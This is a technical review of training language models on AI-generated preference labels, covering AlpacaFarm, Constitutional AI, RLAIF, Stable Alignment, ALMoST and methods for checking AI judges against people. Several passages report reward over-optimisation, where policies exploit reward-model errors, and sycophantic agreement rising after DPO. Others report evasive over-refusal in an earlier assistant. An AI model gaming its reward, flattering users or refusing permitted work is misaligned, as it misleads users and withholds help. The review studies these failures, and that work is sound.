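Dubois and colleagues trained one set of models on human labels, one on labels from the noisy pool, and one on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Each source of labels also judged the models trained on them, though the pool judged without the label flips. As the reward-model score went up, win rates rose and then fell with human labels and with the noisy pool, but kept rising with the single GPT-4 prompt. With that prompt, best-of-1,024 also came out far ahead of PPO, the reverse of the ranking with human labels.

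The reward model infers preferences from a limited number of labels. When many labels are wrong, it learns some of the errors and gives certain poor answers high scores. Best-of-n will seldom come across one of these answers among four candidates, but it is much more likely to find one among 1,024, and it selects the candidate with the highest score. PPO leads to the same result by adjusting the language model towards whatever scores well.

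GPT-4 with a fixed prompt is very consistent in its choices, so the reward model can learn its preferences closely. The same prompt then judges the finished answers, so answers that the reward model scores highly will usually do well in the final evaluation too, even if GPT-4's preferences are odd. The experiment therefore can't detect errors that the labels and the final judge share.

A further experiment tested the pool of 13 raters and the random flips separately. The pool without flips showed no over-optimisation, even though its variance was much closer to the human level than the single prompt's. Adding flips to the single GPT-4 prompt produced some over-optimisation. The effect was strongest with both, but the flips contributed more to it than the more elaborate mix of three models and 13 prompts.

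Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. They therefore partly built in the resemblance between the human and simulated curves, which makes it weaker evidence about people. Their case would have been stronger if they had measured how often people contradict themselves and found that this amount of noise reproduced the decline.

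Dubois and colleagues hypothesize that noise partly causes the decline with human labels, but this also remains uncertain. People also make systematic mistakes, such as missing a false date in a fluent paragraph, and random label flips don't imitate those.

The two declines may differ, judging by the lengths of the answers. With human labels, PPO's answers shrank from an average of 683 characters at step 40 to 496 at step 200. With simulated labels, they grew from 638 characters at step 20 to 863 at step 80. This isn't a clean comparison, because the steps and penalty settings differed. But the simulation could mislead a researcher studying how a model gets worse when it trains for too long on human feedback.

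### How people judged the models trained in simulation

Dubois and colleagues also had crowdworkers judge answers from models that were trained on simulated labels and not retrained on human labels. AlpacaFarm was not designed for this use.

| Model | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55 |
| Best-of-16 with human labels | 51 |
| PPO on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
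| Starting model, before any preference training | 44 |
| PPO on labels from the noisy pool | 43 |

People rated the model trained with PPO on the noisy pool's labels one point lower than the starting model, a difference within the margin of error. The simulated judges rated it ten points higher. The simulation was thus a good forecast of what PPO would do with human labels, although training on its labels gave no detectable improvement in human ratings. PPO on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt, which had given the misleading picture of over-optimisation, closed about half the gap in human ratings between the starting model and the model trained on human labels.

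One published example illustrates what PPO changed. Asked "Who made Berlin?", the starting model replied in one sentence that the German people did. The model trained on the noisy pool's labels wrote a long, invented history in which the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" settled the area around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". The model trained on human labels also wrote at length, and described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor who expanded the city. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether preference training improved the models' knowledge or accuracy. If the crowdworkers mostly rewarded detail, a 55% win rate measures how often they preferred the more detailed answer.

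Dubois and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Training against a simulator that behaves more like people leads to more over-optimisation and so produces worse models. They recommend the noisy pool for comparing methods and a single consistent rater for training a model that people will use.

The advice is sensible, but the trade-off can't be a general law. A perfectly faithful simulator would produce the same labels as the crowdworkers, and PPO on those labels reached 55%, the best result in the table, even though they were also noisy, with a variance of 0.35. The weaker results from simulated labels must therefore come from something specific to this simulator, not from faithfulness to people.

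Part of the trouble is probably that the pool's labels are noisier than people's. The pool's preferences also differ from those of the crowdworkers, who were the judges, and averaging out the noise doesn't remove that difference. Dubois and colleagues compared the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human labels for the same comparison. The two differed 38% of the time for the pool without flips and 35% for the pool with them. Random flips shouldn't bring the pool closer to people, so the three-point difference suggests how rough these estimates are. The true disagreement is also likely to be smaller, because four people are too few to establish what most people would choose. Even so, the simulated labels seem to combine human-like noise with preferences that only loosely match people's.

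The single GPT-4 prompt's preferences also differ from people's. One of the group's best GPT-4 prompts disagreed with the human majority 33% of the time. But the single prompt adds almost no noise, so the reward model learns its preferences well, and those preferences overlap with people's enough to help. Stanford CRFM calls this kind of direct transfer brittle because it depends on picking the right simulated rater, and notes that it works less well than retraining on human labels.

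The group stopped imitating noise in its later work on AlpacaEval, which scores finished models. AlpacaEval's documentation recommends raters with a variance below about 0.2 so that results are reproducible, though it notes that more variance can be desirable for simulating people. AlpacaFarm had counted its raters' preference for long answers as a point in its favour, but AlpacaEval's documentation suggests that this preference may be a bias among the crowdworkers and advises against raters that share it too strongly.

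### A judge much stronger than the model it trains

AlpacaFarm depends on what Dubois and colleagues call an oracle, a language model much more powerful than the one being trained. In 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, with win rates of 79% and 37% respectively. A judge that much stronger can usually tell which of two weak answers is better, and its mistakes are less likely to match the smaller model's.

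Researchers who study small models can easily find a stronger model to act as the rater. Dubois and colleagues point out that a developer building a state-of-the-art model cannot, because no stronger model exists. They suggest that future work explore using the same model as both rater and learner, but none of their experiments show whether the rankings would stay the same in that case.

The experiments are also narrow in other ways. Every trained model started from LLaMA-7B, the instructions were fairly simple, and each conversation ended after one answer. Dubois and colleagues don't expect these limits to matter much for AlpacaFarm's usefulness, though they ask its users to stay vigilant. A more specific reason for caution is that they set the amount of noise to reproduce the results of one small group of crowdworkers. A group with better training or clearer guidelines would presumably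 be more consistent, and a simulator that flips 25% of its preferences would then show over-optimisation starting too early.

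## Training directly on a model's judgements

Labels from AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 prompt matched human judgements less closely than labels from the pool of 13 raters, but people preferred the model trained on the single prompt's labels. Developers who only want a good assistant can therefore use whichever labels produce the best model.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF but takes some or all of its preference labels from a language model. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) credits Constitutional AI (2022) with introducing it. The other founding experiments date from 2023 and 2024. All of these experiments used models far behind today's best, so their numerical results are out of date, but developers still train on AI preference labels.

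### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that would refuse harmful requests and explain why. Crowdworkers had rewarded Anthropic's earlier assistant for evasive replies to such requests, so it learned to give them and sometimes stayed evasive for the rest of the conversation.

Bai and colleagues started with a model that human feedback had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these prompts and a model wrote another 140,335. In one example, somebody asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises against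 hacking. The model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using one of 16 written principles drawn at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions, adding answers to ordinary requests so that it stayed helpful.

Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, leaving them out made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were. Bai and colleagues kept them because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. But if a good revision comes after a mistaken critique, the critique probably doesn't explain the revision.

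In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model then receives the conversation, a principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The probabilities that this second model assigns to (A) and (B) become the preference label. This produced 182,831 labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and trained one reward model on both.

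People therefore still judged helpfulness. For harmlessness, they mainly wrote the principles, though they also supplied worked examples and many of the prompts. Bai and colleagues chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and think a wider group should redevelop them. Over-trained versions of the model became harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help. With human raters, this change would have required new instructions and a new round of labelling.

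Crowdworkers judged the finished model more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, the researchers had told them to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. The people who produced the human training labels had followed older instructions that simply asked about harm. The finished model was almost never evasive, so the new instructions favoured it, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the change probably lowered the human-feedback model's scores. The experiment shows that AI harm labels can train a good model, but not that they are better than human labels collected under the same instructions.

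### From two probabilities to a reward

Constitutional AI mixed AI labels with human ones, so it could not show how well AI labels work alone. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI labels alone with human labels. The largest version of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 model family, labelled the answers, and the smallest version learned from those labels.

The labelling prompt begins with instructions and sometimes a few worked examples. It then gives the request and two answers, and ends with "Preferred Response=" or something similar. For summaries, the best prompt defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. It also had the model explain which summary was better, and the software added this explanation to the prompt before the model chose.

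The software reads the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next piece of text, without having the model write its choice. It then rescales the two probabilities to add up to one. If "1" has probability 0.48 and "2" has 0.12, the rescaled preference is 0.8 to 0.2.

Since the order of the answers can affect the choice, the software runs the prompt again with the answers swapped and averages the results. Suppose answer A gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The label is

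$$\frac{0.8 + 0.6}{2} = 0.7$$

If A had received 0.9 when shown first and 0.2 when shown second, the average would be 0.55, which is reasonably close to a tie because the verdict depended on the order.

The 0.7 is a *soft label*. A hard label would record only that A won. For a soft label $q$ and a difference $d$ between the two reward-model scores, the training penalty is

$$L = -q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(d))$$

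Here $\sigma(d)$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that A is preferred. With $q = 0.7$, the penalty is smallest when $\sigma(d)$ is also 0.7, which happens when A's score is 0.85 above B's. A hard label sets $q$ to 1, so the penalty keeps falling as A's lead grows, however large it already is. A soft label therefore sets a target for the size of A's lead as well as indicating which answer should score higher.

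Training on a judge's probabilities helps only if they reflect how often the judge is right. Bai and colleagues found that their judge was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that choices made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Using the probabilities as soft labels worked much better than using hard labels. But when the judge reasoned step by step first, it usually named a winner in its explanation, which pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A label of 0.99 corresponds to a score lead of about 4.6, and a label of 0.6 to a lead of only 0.41. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme answers. Unlike AlpacaFarm's label flips, the limit shrinks the leads without adding errors.

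Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on the soft labels to score the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning. They used REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The reward model has a weakness in that it learns from answers the assistant wrote before training. As the assistant changes, its answers look less and less like the ones the reward model has seen. *Direct RLAIF* removes the reward model and has the judge rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The software again reads probabilities, this time for all ten ratings, and takes the average:

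$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i)$$

If the judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is 7.1, which the software rescales to between −1 and 1. The judge has to run on every answer the assistant produces in training, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge to save computing power. Ordinary RLAIF needs the judge only once, to label the data, so a developer can use a bigger one.

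Later evidence gives some support to scoring answers one at a time. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) measured how often each kind of judgement matched human choices, across several models. With the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, direct scores agreed with people on 79% of summaries and 74% of helpfulness comparisons, against 73% and 68% for pairwise choices. But the pairwise figures average the agreement rates for the two orders in which the answers can be shown, whereas Lee and colleagues average the probabilities before choosing a winner. If people chose answer A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the first method counts half a success and the second a full one. This difference may explain some of the advantage of direct scores.

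### What people thought of the results

Lee and colleagues had people rank answers from the models they trained, with three raters for each item. The human labels for the RLHF models came from existing datasets, OpenAI's for summaries of Reddit posts and Anthropic's for dialogue. The table shows how often people preferred the first model named, with estimates of that rate for answers of equal length.

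| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Direct RLAIF over the starting model | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |

On both tasks, AI labels worked about as well as human ones, with no statistically significant difference between RLAIF and RLHF. Much of the improvement in summaries came from length. RLAIF's summaries averaged 164 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model's, and adjusting for length removes more than half of RLAIF's lead over that model. RLHF's lead shrinks by the same amount, so the two methods still perform about equally well.

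For harmlessness, raters judged each answer separately and called 88% of RLAIF's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. This is the only task on which AI labels clearly did better than human labels. But the harmless rate doesn't measure usefulness, and a model that refused every request would score 100%. Given the trouble Anthropic had with evasive answers, a higher harmless rate alone is weak evidence of a better assistant.

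The finding of parity has limits too. Lee and colleagues tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after they corrected for length, neither human nor AI labels produced a meaningful improvement. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone. The RLHF models also involved some AI feedback, because a model judge helped to pick the final version of every trained model.

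One of the published summaries illustrates how a rater can miss mistakes. The original post describes a computer bought for 5,000 kroner and a monitor for about 2,000. The RLAIF summary gives the computer's price as 7,000, while the RLHF summary gives both prices correctly. The paper presents both summaries as better than the starting model's, which left the prices out. In other cases, the RLHF summary contained an invented detail. A blind comparison of 70 pairs found no significant difference between the two methods in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

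Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels, but people liked the finished language models equally. The reward models' accuracy on summaries was 79.3% with human labels and 74.2% with AI labels. On helpful dialogue, it was 76.0% and 67.8%.

A comparison of two labelling prompts supports the same conclusion. Labels from a detailed prompt with reasoning agreed with people slightly more often than labels from a basic prompt, but the reward model trained on them predicted people's preferences less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%). People still preferred the assistant trained with that reward model 59% of the time. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a reward model's accuracy can be a poor guide to the quality of the assistant trained with it.

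Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human one $0.67. They based the first figure on GPT-4's prices at the time, although PaLM 2 did the labelling, and they left out the cost of training human raters.

### When the judge is no stronger than the model

AlpacaFarm used a judge far stronger than the model it trained, so it did not show what would happen without one. Lee and colleagues tested this on summaries by replacing the largest PaLM 2 judge with the smallest, which was the same size as the model being trained. The small judge matched people's choices 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the large one. But people still preferred the resulting model to the starting model 68% of the time, against 71% with the large judge, and the difference was not statistically significant.

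In direct RLAIF on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting assistant were the same model with identical weights. People preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time.

A model can probably learn from its own judgements because recognising a better answer is easier than writing one. If a model writes a good answer one time in five and can usually tell when it has, reinforcement learning can make good answers more common. Averaging over both orders may also have helped the weak judge of summaries, because verdicts that depended on the order would often have ended up near 0.5 and had little effect on the reward model. Neither explanation offers a way to correct mistakes that the judge doesn't recognise.

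### A simulated society of raters

A judge can also explain what is wrong with an answer. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a training method on such explanations, using 100 model-driven agents placed on a ten-by-ten grid. One agent answers a controversial question, such as a request for dangerous advice. Its neighbours rate the answer and give their reasons, and the agent revises it. Each agent keeps a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent. ChatGPT, as an outside observer, rates answers on how well they fit social values and how engaging they are.

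The researchers ran three such societies, each on a different OpenAI model, with 9,662 questions from Anthropic's data. They collected 169,000 training examples. Their method, Stable Alignment, first trains a model to favour highly rated answers, then to write feedback, and finally to criticise and correct a bad answer. The first and last stages use the loss

$$J = J_{\text{best}} + \lambda \sum_i \max\{J_{\text{best}} - J_i + (r_{\text{best}} - r_i)M,\; 0\}$$

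Here $J_{\text{best}}$ is small when the model is likely to produce the highest-rated answer, $J_i$ is the same quantity for a lower-rated answer, the $r$ terms are ratings, and $M$ and $\lambda$ are constants. If the best answer is rated 7, $J_i$ must exceed $J_{\text{best}}$ by $4M$ for an answer rated 3, but only by $M$ for an answer rated 6. The ratings therefore work much like soft labels, without a reward model.

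On a ten-point scale, human raters gave Stable Alignment 7.35, compared with 6.54 for DPO and 5.49 for the model before this training. On a test meant to imitate attempts to break the model's safeguards, the scores were 8.23, 5.83 and 2.52. The test adds a bad answer to the end of each request, a format very close to that of the final training stage. The model may have learned to handle that format more than to resist manipulation in general, which would also explain why it scored higher with the added bad answers than without them.

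All the competing training methods used data from the same simulation, so the experiment provides much evidence about how to use such data but little about whether it is as good as human feedback. The ratings also aren't a survey of public opinion, because the agents follow a rule that rewards them for better-aligned answers. Liu and colleagues warn that simulations with publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream values.

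### Ranking answers without reading them

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) bases preference labels on the model and prompt that produced each answer, without asking any model which answer is better. Its system, ALMoST, assumes that larger models give better answers than smaller ones, and that more and better examples in the prompt help. It therefore labels an answer from a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model with five examples as better than one from a 13-billion-parameter model with three, whatever the two answers contain.

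Kim and colleagues admit that the rule is often wrong, so they filter the results. They drop answers with phrases such as "I don't know", along with pairs in which the answer labelled better is suspiciously short. They then keep only the pairs whose label matches the ranking of a reward model trained on questions and answers from StackExchange. This brings back some human judgement, because people on StackExchange vote on answers. They collected five answers to each of 10,000 requests, enough for 100,000 pairs, and kept about 13,700.

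The filters are essential. The reward model trained on the filtered labels agreed with human helpfulness preferences 65.2% of the time. Without the filter for phrases and length, it agreed only 55.5% of the time, worse than the 59.4% from always picking the longer answer. Kim and colleagues note that 65.2% is about 90% of the 71.8% they achieved with a full set of human labels. Guessing would score 50%, though, so ALMoST's gain over chance was about 15 points, or 70% of the 22-point gain from human labels.

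ALMoST also uses a simulated user. One LLaMA model writes the human's side of short conversations, another plays the assistant, and the reward model picks the best of four replies. GPT-4 rated a model trained on these conversations above Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, 54% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained without the reward model's selection. The finished assistant beat three larger open models about 75% of the time, but it did not beat Vicuna or ChatGPT. GPT-4 was the only judge, so these results don't show whether people would have agreed.

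### AI labels in recent training recipes

A simpler version of ALMoST's idea is now part of an openly documented training recipe. For Tülu 3, a set of open models from 2024, GPT-4o scored answers to 271,000 requests, and the highest-scoring answer to each became the preferred one in a pair. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that this scoring cost about $10,000. It replaces GPT-4o with a rule that always prefers a small model's answer to an even smaller model's. The paper claims that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is very good.

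*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that further fine-tuning on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B, a larger open model, made the Olmo reasoning model worse. The same reasoning became useful in DPO training, where it served as the preferred response in pairs whose other response came from a much weaker model. The report describes this stage as a way to improve the model's abilities, whereas preference training had mostly been a way to match human values. The stage does not involve predicting what human raters would prefer.

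Olmo 3 still used an AI judge for part of its preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its DPO data contained 125,000 pairs based on model size, 125,000 judged by a GPT model, and 10,000 from longer conversations. DPO more than doubled the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter model went along with users' beliefs, which is called sycophantic agreement. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less sycophantic agreement than training on the size-based pairs alone.

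Having a judge read the answers has an advantage over automatically preferring the larger model's answer. A large model's answers differ from a small model's in many ways besides quality, and size-based labels reward all of those differences. A judge has preferences of its own, but it can at least reject a bad answer from the larger model.

The benefits of size-based pairs also vary. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) paired Qwen3 models of 4 or 32 billion parameters with one of 0.6 billion. The average change across benchmarks was often less than 1% and sometimes negative, so a developer can't assume that a rule that worked for Olmo 3 will help another model.

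In *RightDiff* (2026), an AI judge explains preferences that are already in the data. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, lists the differences between two answers, writes criteria for the request without seeing the answers, applies them and chooses a winner. The researchers discard its work if its choice contradicts the existing label or if it misquotes an answer. Some of the labels come from collections that people helped to check, and others come from code with a deliberately introduced bug, so the better version is known in advance.

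Unlike these recipes, *RLTHF* (2025) tests AI labels against human ones, by training models with DPO on the same data with different labels. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels had a win rate of 49.2%, compared with 55.7% for human labels. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were 59.2% for GPT-4o's labels and 60.2% for human labels, but the gap grew to almost four points with the cheaper GPT-4o mini. The parity that Lee and colleagues found therefore held for summaries but not for dialogue. Both labellers are 2024 models, so a current judge might narrow the gap.

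More AI labels would not remove a gap caused by the judge's bias, which *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines as any difference between the probability that a human prefers an answer and the probability that the AI does. A small number of well-chosen human labels may do more. *RLTHF* trains a reward model on AI labels, adds human labels for 6–7% of the data, and uses the improved reward model to relabel everything. The resulting models beat those trained on AI labels alone and those given the same number of human labels on randomly chosen examples. They also beat models trained entirely on human labels, which the researchers attribute to the removal of noisy and biased examples. The targeted labels came from the same human dataset, so the improvement came from choosing which examples people judged rather than from using better raters.

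## What it means for a simulated rater to agree with people

*RLTHF* compared AI labels with human ones by training a model on each set. This is the most direct test of a simulated rater, but it requires paying for both sets of labels and two rounds of training. A cheaper check is to have people label a sample of the items the simulated rater labeled and measure how often they agree. The result is usually a percentage, and the same figure, such as 65%, can be good or poor.

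### The choice of target

The agreement rate is the share of items on which two raters choose the same answer. With more than two raters, researchers usually average the rate over all pairs.

Many studies compare the judge with a majority vote instead, which tends to produce a higher number because a majority varies less than one person's answer. Suppose each item has an answer that most people favour, and each person independently chooses it 80% of the time. Two people then agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A judge that always picks the favoured answer agrees with any one person 80% of the time, but with the majority of three people 90% of the time. If a study reported 90% for the judge and 68% for people, nearly half of the 22-point gap would come from comparing the judge with a majority rather than with one person.

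A fair human baseline measures the person and the judge against the same target. Researchers hold out one rater and check how often that rater and the judge each agree with the remaining raters. In this example, a held-out rater agrees with the majority of three others 74% of the time, so the judge's lead is 16 points rather than 22.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of target can matter. The researchers measured correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship. On one scoring criterion, individual people's scores had a correlation of 0.474 with each other. The LLM judges' scores had a correlation of 0.418 with individual people's scores and 0.519 with the average of three people's. Whether the judges are above or below the human baseline therefore depends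 on whether the researchers average the human scores first.

### Correcting for chance

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Kappa measures how far they get beyond that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. If a rater chooses between two equally common options, $p_e$ is 50%, so an agreement rate of 65% gives

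$$\kappa = \frac{0.65 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.30$$

AlpacaFarm reports 65% agreement for its simulated pool and 66% for a typical crowdworker, which correspond to kappas of 0.30 and 0.32. Two raters who always agreed on 30% of the items and tossed coins for the rest would also be expected to agree 65% of the time. The pool came close to the human baseline, but that baseline was weak.

The same percentage agreement can give a different kappa if there are more options. With three equally common verdicts, chance agreement is only a third, so 66% agreement gives a kappa of 0.49.

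Raters agree more often by chance when they choose one option much more than the others. If two raters each call 90% of answers safe, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so an agreement rate of 85% gives a kappa of just 0.17. A judge that called every answer safe would agree with either of them 90% of the time, but its kappa would be zero. Safety violations are often rare, so a judge can have a high agreement rate on safety labels without finding any violations.

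Other measures apply the same idea to different kinds of data. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows missing labels and ratings on an ordered scale. On all of them, 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

A human baseline can be low because the raters were careless, the guidelines were vague, or people really want different things, and chance correction can't distinguish these causes. In the first two cases, better raters or clearer guidelines would raise the baseline, and a judge that matched the old baseline might fall short of the new one. If people want different things, even a judge that predicts the majority perfectly will disagree with many individuals.

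### Testing whether a model can replace a person

Neither percent agreement nor kappa has a set threshold above which a model is good enough to replace people. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether it can. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The researcher leaves out one person at a time and, for each item, scores how well the model's label and that person's label each match the labels of the remaining people. For a choice between answers, the score is the share of the remaining people who made the same choice. The researcher then counts how often the model scored at least as well as the person and how often the person scored at least as well as the model, with ties counting for both.

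A model is cheaper than a person, so the test allows it to be slightly worse. Calderon and colleagues set this allowance at 0.1 when the model would replace crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. The model counts as beating a person if the data show, with statistical confidence, that the person's lead is smaller than the allowance. The procedure corrects for running the test several times. If the model beats at least half of the people, the researcher can justify using it in their place.

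Suppose the model and the person left out do equally well on 65 of 100 items, the model does better on 15, and the person does better on 20. Counting ties for both, the model scores 80% and the person scores 85%, a lead of five points. With the allowance of 0.2 used for experts, these results would justify replacing the person with the model, because a true lead of 20 points would be very unlikely to produce them. With the allowance of 0.1 used for crowdworkers, they would not, because 100 items are too few to rule out a true lead of ten points.

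The allowance reflects costs as well as accuracy, which is why this may seem backwards. Because of the allowance, a pass doesn't show that the model is as good as a person, so anyone who reports a pass should also state the allowance.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, using six models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight of the ten. On a ninth, which involves rating summaries, two models passed once their prompts included four worked examples. Asking models to reason step by step made many of the results worse.

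No model passed on the remaining dataset, MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations between a user and an assistant. Of the ten datasets, this one is the closest to a simulated rater's job. The experts chose from three possible verdicts and agreed with each other 66% of the time, while GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time. With plain instructions, GPT-4o didn't beat any of the three experts in the test, even with the most generous allowance, although it had reached the human level by the usual comparison.

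The failure may reflect the human labels as much as GPT-4o. Most MT-Bench items had labels from only two of the three experts, so leaving one out meant comparing GPT-4o with a single person. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model is unlikely to pass when the remaining annotators are inconsistent, because it becomes hard to tell whether the model or the excluded annotator represents them better. Failing the test means the evidence doesn't justify replacing people with the model, but it doesn't show that the model is a worse judge.

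Results also varied within datasets. Every model that could process images passed on questions about the colour of skin lesions but struggled with questions about their shape. When the task was to assess emotional support for queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine aspects. A researcher who has validated a judge on one question can't assume it will pass on a related one.

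A judge gets the best possible score on this test by always predicting the majority's choice. AlpacaFarm's label flips would therefore lower a rater's score, although Dubois and colleagues added them to make the simulation more realistic. The test suits a developer who wants one good label per item, but not a researcher who wants to reproduce the spread of human opinion.

### When different people label different items

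The Alternative Annotator Test requires the same group of people to label the whole sample. Preference data seldom meets this requirement, because a large pool of raters may contribute only a few judgements each, and many published datasets don't record who labelled what.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the original test, remove this requirement in *ALTRA-TEST*. Their test draws three human labels for each item and replaces one at random with the model's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels with alpha for the mixed ones. If the model has learned what people agree on, the swap should reduce agreement only slightly, if at all, and may even raise it.

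The allowance depends on how much people disagree. By default, the swap may increase disagreement by up to 10%. If the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06, to 0.34. If the human alpha is 0.80, it may fall only to 0.78. The software repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the items, and the model passes if alpha falls by no more than the allowance in at least 95% of them.

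Omar and colleagues first tried the test on simulated data, where they knew the correct labels. With 200 items, it accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88% of the more accurate models. They then tried it on photographs with known labels. It accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

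They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Eleven of the datasets did not meet the requirements of the earlier tests. With step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With whichever prompt worked best for each model, they passed in 95, or 47%. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, since a model with up to five attempts has more chances to pass by luck.

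Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same number as Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model. The task mattered more than the model. All the models passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none did when judging persuasiveness or loneliness. On loneliness, the human raters had an alpha of 0.90, and swapping in a model's label lowered it to 0.61 or less.

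Human agreement on comparisons of AI-generated outputs is often too low for the test to be informative. Human alpha was between 0.01 and 0.12 on sets of generated images, video and speech. The test's allowance grows as people disagree more, so a model that answers at random can start to pass when human alpha is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref, a collection of human preferences between written answers, meets that condition with an alpha of 0.28. Swapping in a label from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while one from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

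A model can also pass by matching most people well and a minority badly. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when all the raters were pooled. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups, and the other three failed among Latinx raters.

The test also cannot detect a mistake that the model shares with people. In the earlier example of two historical accounts, a judge that missed the wrong date, as most people did, would be more likely to pass than one that caught it. Both tests therefore measure how well a model predicts people's shared judgement, and give much less evidence of how useful it would be for training another model.

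### Three recent validations

In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants encourage unhealthy attachment. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether a reply broke a specific rule, such as the rules against claiming to have a human life or flattering the user. In *PanicToCalm*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a model to counsel people during panic attacks. GPT-4o acted as a simulated user by playing the client, and it also rated the counsellor's replies to produce preference labels. Mukherjee and colleagues had five models score answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, and three human raters scored each of 1,182 answers.

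| Study | Judgement | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, 90 replies | Does the reply break a rule? | kappa 0.71 | kappa 0.76 |
| Huang and colleagues, 180 further replies | Does the reply break a rule? | kappa 0.65 | kappa 0.73 |
| Lee and colleagues, 50 pairs | Which counselling reply is better? | 88% agreement with the majority of three experts | AC2 0.415 |
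| Mukherjee and colleagues | Task quality | correlation 0.418 | correlation 0.474 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Hallucinations | correlation 0.239 | correlation 0.364 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Linguistic acceptability | correlation 0.207 | correlation 0.357 |

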